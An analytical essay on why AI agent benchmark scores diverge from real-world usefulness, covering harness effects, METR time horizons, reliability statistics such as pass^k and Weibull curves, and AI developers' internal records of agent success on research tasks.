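The difference between those scores came from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every developer's model alike, while its provider adapter lets a model use its developer's own features for managing the context window, in this case OpenAI's. The latest results follow the same pattern. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% for $24,200 with the standard harness and 100.0% for $4,100 with the adapter.

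The standard figure is the right one for comparing models, because it holds the harness constant. The adapter's figure is also a reasonable measure of what an agent can do, since an agent includes its harness and customers can use the features OpenAI designed. However, ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a system retains what it has found out, and software that manages the context window may do part of that job for the model. The 100% score is therefore evidence that the model and software together can learn the rules of a small world within one session, but not that the model has changed and would start the next session knowing more.

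Some users disliked working with GPT-6.2 Astra despite its perfect score. The 30-person team at Every, which tries new models on its own coding, writing and design, reported that nobody who tested Astra switched back to it, and that it stopped too early when asked to build something from start to finish. Mowshowitz finds the model very intelligent but poor at working out what a user wants. These are impressions, and other users in the same round-up praise it for mathematics and code review. Still, an agent could master ARC-AGI-3 and disappoint in an office because the two give different feedback. The test's environments have hidden rules, but they react to each move and have a definite winning state. A colleague with unstated wishes may give no feedback until the work is finished, and may then be able to say only that something isn't right.

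### Tasks that only an expert can mark

Kinniment and colleagues included some judgement tasks from AI research in METR's November 2026 evaluations. One was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which is METR's own field. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

The same account reports, more favourably, that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Perhaps the bar is a minimum of competence, which a design can meet without adding anything to what METR already has. If so, the models improved over the year, but not enough for METR to want their designs. These labels don't show how fast the models improved, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline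 above" is unknown, so a doubling time can't be calculated. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). In September, METR (2026) had used LMCA as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic presents LMCA as a test of *conceptual reasoning*, meaning reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and nobody can practically verify the answer, so one must rely on argument.

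Such a question has no answer key, so the makers of LMCA built one from expert opinion. Experts rate each argument by hand on seven dimensions, among them its strength, its correctness and its overall quality, and they discuss large disagreements and revise their ratings. The model then rates the same arguments. As Epoch AI explains, its score is the correlation between its overall ratings, m, and the average of the experts' overall ratings, h, multiplied by 100:

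score = 100 × cov(m, h) / (σₘ σₕ)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation of each set. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings. The makers estimate from the agreement between these ratings that the best possible score is about 85, since experts differ.

Because LMCA scores are correlations with expert ratings, a model that rated every argument 20 points too high would lose nothing, as long as it separated the good arguments from the bad ones as the experts did. Any shortfall therefore means that the model didn't tell better arguments from worse ones as the experts would. This doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the standard is a panel's opinion and a panel can share a mistake. But an agent that ranks arguments differently from careful specialists is unlikely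 to replace them in deciding which line of research to pursue.

GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on another test of judgement, TasteVal, which is meant to measure "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Mowshowitz suspects that it may instead measure the design of experiments, notes that the writer Gwern has found serious problems with it, and thinks that some of the answers might have leaked. Given these doubts, the record does little to offset METR's finding that its staff had no use for the models' evaluation designs.

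### Code that passes its tests

Programming is among the easiest kinds of work to mark automatically, but even there, work that passes the tests may not be accepted. METR (2026) studied solutions to the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four *maintainers*, who review proposed changes to open-source projects and decide whether to merge them into the official version, reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder). They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure already accounts for noise in the maintainers' decisions, since a reviewer may reject a good change.

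If the same proportion held for an agent with a score of 60%, it would have produced an acceptable change for about 30% of the problems. METR does not see this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no comments, whereas a human contributor would normally get a list of objections and try again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Still, passing the tests was no substitute for a reviewer, because the maintainers could not have known from the test results which half to reject.

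Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers of open-source projects write tests to confirm one particular change, and these tests may reject another that works equally well. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about a sixth. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because tests that are too strict understate a model's ability to fix the bug, while tests that are too narrow accept fixes that nobody would want in their software.

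The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem the *evaluation gap*. Results on tests before a system's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky the system will be in practice. The causes include outdated tests, tests whose questions have ended up in the training data, and tests that cover too narrow a set of tasks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on an earlier update to the same series, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl add that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

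In the results above, the gap between benchmark scores and real performance varies too much to correct with a fixed discount. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 83.5% to 20.6% when the tasks became longer and more realistic. Human review cut the passing changes on SWE-bench Verified by half. On ARC-AGI-3, however, moving to a harness closer to the developer's own product raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. An evaluation can therefore understate what a finished product will do, which is more dangerous than overstating it for anyone concerned with risk.

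### How quickly low scores go out of date

Low scores have been poor evidence of what AI cannot do. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observes that many prominent claims about tasks beyond AI's reach were quickly proved false, and that it has become difficult to create a benchmark that lasts. The tests in this section mostly support his view. The best score on the original OSWorld roughly doubled in about a year. On ARC-AGI-3, where language models must learn the rules of unfamiliar games, the best standard score rose from under 1% at launch to 70.3% eight months later.

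Low scores are sometimes partly due to the tools an agent is allowed to use. Most of the official results on OSWorld 2.0 come from agents that can act only through the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that also lets the agent type commands on the same machine, so it can inspect files, run scripts and process long documents directly. Commercial agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex already combine these ways of working, so a test that allows only mouse and keyboard may measure the restriction as much as the model. However, the *LongHorizon-Harness* results are not strictly comparable with the official ones, because the same Qwen model carried out the tasks, played the simulated user and was used in the marking.

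The reply is a strong answer to anyone who treats a low score as a permanent limit, but a much weaker argument that the work behind the test will soon be automated. When agents had nearly mastered OSWorld's tasks, which took people two minutes, the same agents failed four out of five tasks that took an hour or two. Phone-based tests went through a similar cycle. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld as saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks in a single app, and reports that a successor with longer tasks across several apps restores some room for improvement. A low score on a harder test means that the earlier high score covered less of the job than the first test's name suggested. It doesn't reveal a new weakness, since the harder test's makers chose its tasks because agents already failed at that kind of work.

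On present evidence, agents lag most in work where finding out what to do is part of the task. In METR's evaluation-design task, the model has to decide what would be worth measuring. In OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to discover part of what the user wants from old reports, late emails and questions it must think to ask. GDPval, like the programming tests, comes with complete instructions, and its best reported score rose from 47.6% to 83.0% in about six months. Human professionals mark GDPval, so this rise doesn't fit the explanation that agents improve quickly only where a program can do the marking.

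## Reliability across repeated runs and many steps

Agents are less reliable on longer jobs because they have more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. To complete 99.9% of such jobs, it could make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

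This problem is called *compounding error*. Jacobs reports in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents* that Utkarsh Kanwat, an engineer who has worked on more than a dozen production systems, cited it as a reason not to expect fully autonomous agents in 2025. Companies need at least 99.9% reliability from such systems, which is very hard to reach over many steps.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that they all carry the same risk, and that a single error ruins the job. The last assumption is the weakest. Programmers constantly make mistakes, but they run the code, read the error message and fix the problem. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. This has the same effect as lowering its error rate to 0.1%, so it completes the 100-step job 90% of the time instead of 37%.

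Agents have become better at this kind of repair. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 by a later model, and found the later one much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. But the agents in OSWorld 2.0 still put little effort into such repair. Feedback may explain the difference, since broken code usually produces an error message and a wrong amount on an expense claim does not. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, may also be impossible to undo by the time the agent notices them.

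### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results resemble radioactive decay. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute no matter how long it has already lasted. Ord proposed that an agent likewise has a constant chance of failing in each further minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. The agent's 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

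p = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. An agent is less likely to complete two days' work than one because it has to succeed on both days. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p as T₅₀ multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. For 80% the multiplier is 0.322, so the 16-hour agent has an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. For 99% the multiplier is 0.0145, so its horizon is about 14 minutes.

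Ord's model is a version of compounding error that doesn't depend on what counts as a step. An hour-long task carries the same risk of failure whether one treats it as a single piece of work or as six ten-minute pieces. Ord took the model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

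Ord also used the model to calculate how much later agents would reach a given horizon at higher success rates. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the delays would shrink to about six months and 22 months. These estimates assume that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times for the 80% and 50% horizons, 204 and 207 days, but nobody has measured the growth of the 99% horizon.

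### Measured 80% horizons are shorter

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes, about 40% less than Ord's half-life model predicts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The 80% horizons of the models in the original study were also shorter than predicted, at between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons rather than about a third. Agents are therefore less reliable on fairly short tasks than a constant risk of failure implies.

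Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

p = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's half-life model. The risk of failure per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer if κ is below 1, and to rise if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Ord accepted this result in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and gave up the constant failure rate.

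The table compares these two curves with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves also pass through METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 25% |
| Logistic | 3 h 6 min | 4 min | 36% |
| Weibull (κ = 0.69) | 3 h 6 min | 2 min | 33% |

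The data don't show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted seven better, because the two curves are nearly identical at moderate success rates. They diverge at very high success rates: in the fits Ord discusses, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals about 16 months of progress.

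METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at a failure rate of about one in 10,000 would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The table's figures of 14, four and two minutes are therefore extrapolations.

Even the 80% horizon could mean either the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter, since a random one-hour task may be unusually hard for its length. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that the choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that averaging over random tasks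 is correct. That definition is also the relevant one for an employer, who has to hand over whatever work comes in.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

If the risk of failure fell during a task, an agent halfway through a long job would deserve more trust than one that had just started. The risk seems to fall more for people than for agents. Hamilton estimates κ at 0.37 for the people in METR's data and suggests that they are better at correcting their errors. In METR's original results, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. A constant risk would give only 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord gave this figure as 6.25%, which understates how far people's results differ from a constant risk.

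But a curve that combines many tasks can suggest that risk falls over time when it doesn't. An agent with a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half would fail 28% of the time on one-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall by only about 7% of its value between 10-hour and 11-hour tasks, because nearly all the remaining successes would come from the easier kind. The risk per hour is constant within every task but appears to decline in the combined curve. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The human curve has the same weakness, because it also combines people of different ability.

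*Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses repeated runs to get around the problem. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If two successes are more likely than that, the total risk grows faster than the length of the task. For the median model in METR's newer data, two successes at a task were about as likely as one success at a task 1.6 times as long. None of the main analyses found a falling risk for any model, and the results for the five strongest models in the older data suggested that the risk does not fall.

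This is evidence against Ord's revised view, but it isn't strong. The result for the strongest models disappeared when the analysis of the newer data included only tasks that people had been timed on. The result also depends on assumptions about METR's runs that can't be verified from the data. Even if the effect is real, it could arise because errors accumulate during a task or because tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents from the start. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

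*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also concludes that the risk rises with each step, but its projections are hard to compare with Ord's. It reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, whereas raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%.

### Succeeding on every attempt

Reliability also matters for short jobs that an agent repeats many times. Researchers distinguish *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. The accounting results of 21.5% and 2.6% were pass@8 and pass^8 scores, though for different models.

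To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers run it n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and k is four, the estimate is 70/210, or 33%. A benchmark's score is the average of this estimate over its tasks.

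τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same request. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled 61% of requests on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every request had been equally hard, it would have handled only 2% on all eight, so it must have succeeded consistently at some requests and rarely at others.

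An agent's consistency matters as much as its average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same 80 out of 100 tasks, while the other has an 80% chance on each. The first agent's pass^8, the share of tasks it can be expected to complete in all eight of eight runs, is 80%, and the second's is 17%. A manager can learn which jobs to trust the first agent with, but has to check everything the second one does.

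METR's agents fall between these extremes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts when tasks are about 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon. If that ratio held, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of just under seven hours.

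### Whether reliability improves as fast as accuracy

The broadest study of the question, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026), uses twelve measurements to cover four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it copes with changed conditions, such as a failed tool or a reworded request. *Predictability* is whether its confidence indicates when it is right. *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

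The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline requests because earlier work had found errors in them. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

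Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their outcomes often differed too. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

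The results on confidence matter especially to anyone who hopes to rely on spot checks. Recent models have better *calibration*, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to how often they are right. They have not consistently improved at *discrimination*, which is giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its user knows that one answer in five is wrong but can't tell which from the reported confidence. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors.

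Agents now break rules less often, and their most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the first version, described modest improvement over 18 months. The final version covers 24 months and corrects an error readers found in the consistency calculation, but its main finding is still that the improvement is small. It predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models that led in autumn 2026, and it used only one harness for each benchmark.

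It also seems to conflict with METR's finding that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. On METR's curves, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 50% of one-hour software tasks in early 2025, and one using Claude Mythos Preview failed about 9% in spring 2026.

Much of the conflict may come from the definition of consistency. To measure it separately from accuracy, the Princeton researchers score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds in four out of five gets 0.36. A model that learns to do a task most of the time therefore scores lower than one that can never do it, so rapid progress on hard tasks can look like stagnation. The score does show that agents keep acquiring abilities they can't yet use consistently, but for someone with a fixed job to hand over, pass^k on that job is more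 useful because it rises with accuracy.

### Sikka's argument that some tasks are too complex

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka of Vianai Systems and Varin Sikka of Stanford University argue that training cannot remove every such failure. Their argument starts from the amount of computation a language model performs. To process a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a model performs roughly N² × d operations, regardless of the prompt's content. On their computer, a small Llama model always performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or contained an equation to solve.

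Some tasks need more operations than that. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices with the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications, and listing every possible string of a given length takes exponentially many steps. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a machine with substantially more computing time can solve problems it otherwise could not. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given a task of n³ complexity or higher will "unavoidably hallucinate", and that an agent built on it will too. One agent can't reliably check another's work either, because checking may be just as hard. For example, confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes.

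The limit on a single pass through the model is real, but the conclusion is too broad. The theorem is about how computing time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't rule out solving small ones. Multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices takes 8,000 multiplications, far fewer than the 109 billion operations in the Llama example. A model also performs another pass for every token it writes, so it does more computation when it reasons at length. Sikka and Sikka reply that the budget for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks, and cite research by Apple in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

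A stronger reply is that agents can use tools, so they don't have to do the computation inside the model. Solving the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, but a model can write a program of a few lines that lists them all, and the harness can run it on an ordinary computer. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models with and without tools on 18 cases of hard computational problems. It concludes that tools let agents solve problems that the models cannot solve alone, which supports the Sikkas' claim about models without tools but contradicts their extension of it to agents. The Sikkas partly concede the point, since they limit their result to individual models and note that several working together can do more.

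Their argument about checking depends on an unusual demand that the checker use no shortcuts, although route-planning software relies on shortcuts to prove that a route is the shortest. A delivery firm may also be satisfied with a route that visits every customer and is shorter than its present one, and confirming this takes only a few additions. Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that checking a solution often takes far less computation than finding it, and that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if one can identify the other 10%.

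An imperfect checker can still help. Suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts all 90 but rejects eight of the ten wrong ones. Of the 92 answers that get through, two are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 2%. The improvement depends on whether the checker detects the kinds of errors the agent makes. Cook gives the simple example of checking that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, and warns that such checks are necessary but not sufficient. A ledger can balance with a cost in the wrong account, as with the $23,500 that the bookkeeping agent missed.

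## AI developers' records of agents in their own research

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use agents in their own research and have begun to publish records of the results. These records cover work that someone needed done, whereas benchmark makers write tasks and marking schemes for the test. The records are harder to check than benchmark results because the companies choose what to release, outsiders can't see the tasks, and at OpenAI and Anthropic an AI system does the grading.

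### What OpenAI counts as a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers requests that people in its research organisation made to coding agents between January and July. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines records of other agents' work, judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

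The first of these exclusions favours checkable tasks, so OpenAI's success rates probably reveal little about judgement tasks, where agents may do worse.

In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a person helped. Over the preceding six months, someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human help and doesn't set a success rate.

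OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from 18 November, extends the record to October, using a revised method. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes these as completions without human intervention. If the new rates still included tasks completed with human help, and half of the successes had needed it, agents would have completed fewer than 18% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

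Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but at only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests for code that runs finished models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. They succeeded at only 35% of requests to launch a training run, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

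Because these success rates differ so much, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose monitoring makes up 10% of requests and code for running models the other 90%. At the rates above, agents succeed 30% of the time. If monitoring grows to 30% of requests, the average becomes 41%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its improvement, and in its September post it reported notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Researchers could also have handed over harder tasks of the same length as their trust grew, which would lower the average. Measuring success rates on a fixed set of requests with each new model would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the requests.

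### What the researchers use agents for

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful at these success rates. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August and about $2,400 a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, 101 staff were asked what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power.

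These answers show how much the researchers value agents, but not how much agents speed up their research. People tend to be poor judges of what they would give up, and none of these researchers actually had to give anything up. OpenAI has more concrete evidence. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, one team stopped holding them, and posts in a main support channel declined. Agents had taken over at least some of the technical help that colleagues used to give.

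People still chose what to research. High-level planning made up very little of agents' output in the September data. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae, researchers who work on the first stage of training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with all their ideas. So an agent has contributed to original research at least once, in a conversation that a specialist led, though the evidence is the specialists' own recollection.

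### Google's chart and Anthropic's index

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length with its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the chart covers a single period, so it shows success rates for a second company's model but not how fast they are improving.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research work at each level of AI involvement, from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the work was rated AL4, a level at which a person still supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

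The 26% might include tasks that Claude led badly and a supervisor rescued, so it is not a success rate. Nor is it a forecast of how many researchers the company could do without. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the step from AL4 to AL5 removes the supervisor, and growth in supervised work is weak evidence that agents can work unsupervised.

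### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes and the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the Google and OpenAI records with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. He also finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of real tasks agents can handle by a factor of more than 100.

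The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He mentions no such adjustment for Google, so the two figures can't be used to rank the companies. Both also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR tasks that took humans longer were barely more difficult, so even a real difference between nine and 16 minutes might reflect very little difference in ability.

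#### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its conversion into hours

Naam's benchmark estimates depend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fits an ability C to each model, and a difficulty D and slope a to each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because all the benchmarks share one scale of ability, Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests. The index has no natural unit, such as minutes or tasks.

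Naam uses a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has tested, that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, which makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months.

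An error in the conversion rule would change Naam's gap but not remove it. Naam's estimate of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's agents is 1.5 doublings, or about 7.5 points, above METR's 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If a doubling took seven points instead of five, the estimate would fall to 6.5 hours, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 24-fold. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon needs no conversion, although it belongs to an older model from another company, and it is still 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's nine.

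#### Whose time counts

The largest correction to the 33-fold gap is for how well the human in each comparison knows the project. METR's horizons use the times of newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers when METR compared the two. OpenAI estimates how long tasks would take "a human" but doesn't specify how well that person knows the company's systems. If the estimates are for one of its own researchers, the task lengths in the benchmark and the internal record are not directly comparable, and dividing by 5 to 18 reduces the gap to between about two-fold and seven-fold.

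Naam acknowledges this difference but puts it at no more than about tenfold, so he concludes that it can't explain the whole gap. *AI 2027* had also said that benchmark times and real-world times might differ considerably. METR's range extends above tenfold, but it comes from only a few repairs to one organisation's software. It is not known whether a similar ratio applies to a 16-minute request at OpenAI, but it would be fairly easy to find out by timing several researchers and several outside programmers on a sample of the requests.

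For an employer, the experienced employee's time is usually the right measure, because that is the time an agent saves. Correcting the comparison makes METR's chart look less wrong without changing how useful the agents are.

#### Ambiguous requests and harder tasks

OpenAI's two success rates for October allow a rough check of the other explanations. With the geometric mean of each length range as its midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve of the kind METR uses gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, because this calculation does not adjust for faulty requests and extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

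If one request in ten was impossible as written, removing those requests raises the success rates to 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon to 26 minutes. If one in five was impossible, the 80% horizon rises to 44 minutes. Faulty requests could therefore explain a factor of nearly three, but most of the 33-fold gap would remain. Naam also finds that uncertainty about faulty requests doesn't change any of his conclusions much.

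They may matter more to the shape of the curve. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, yet on this curve they fail one in five 15-minute tasks. Length alone is a poor explanation for failures on such short tasks. A misunderstanding, a missing permission or a broken tool can make a task of any length fail, and a better model would reduce only some of these failures.

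Selection bias is harder to correct for, because researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may keep for themselves the tasks that agents have already failed at, which makes the recorded success rates too high, or give agents tedious problems that nobody else wants, which makes the rates too low. Benchmarks also select tasks, so they aren't a representative sample of researchers' work either.

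#### From a working week to a quarter of an hour

The same calculation helps explain how agents can have a horizon of about a working week in tests but only 16 minutes in OpenAI's records. Forty hours is 150 times 16 minutes, but the test figure is for 50% success and OpenAI's is for 80%. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon is about 2.2 hours, which reduces the gap to 18-fold, at the upper end of the ratio METR found between newcomers and maintainers. The remaining factor of eight comes from requiring 80% success instead of 50%.

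The difference in human timing could therefore account for nearly all of the gap at 50% success only if the highest ratio in METR's experiment applies. With the lowest ratio, five, a factor of 3.6 remains unexplained. The messiness of real work is an obvious possible explanation.

#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that real-world performance is falling further behind the benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The table shows the results of the calculation above for both March and October.

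| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

If ECI rises by 14 to 16.4 points a year, Naam's conversion rule predicts that time horizons would grow 3.1- to 3.8-fold over these seven months. The 50% horizon came fairly close to that, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This suggests that agents became much better at long tasks but not much safer to leave unsupervised on short ones, a pattern similar to the slow progress in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found.

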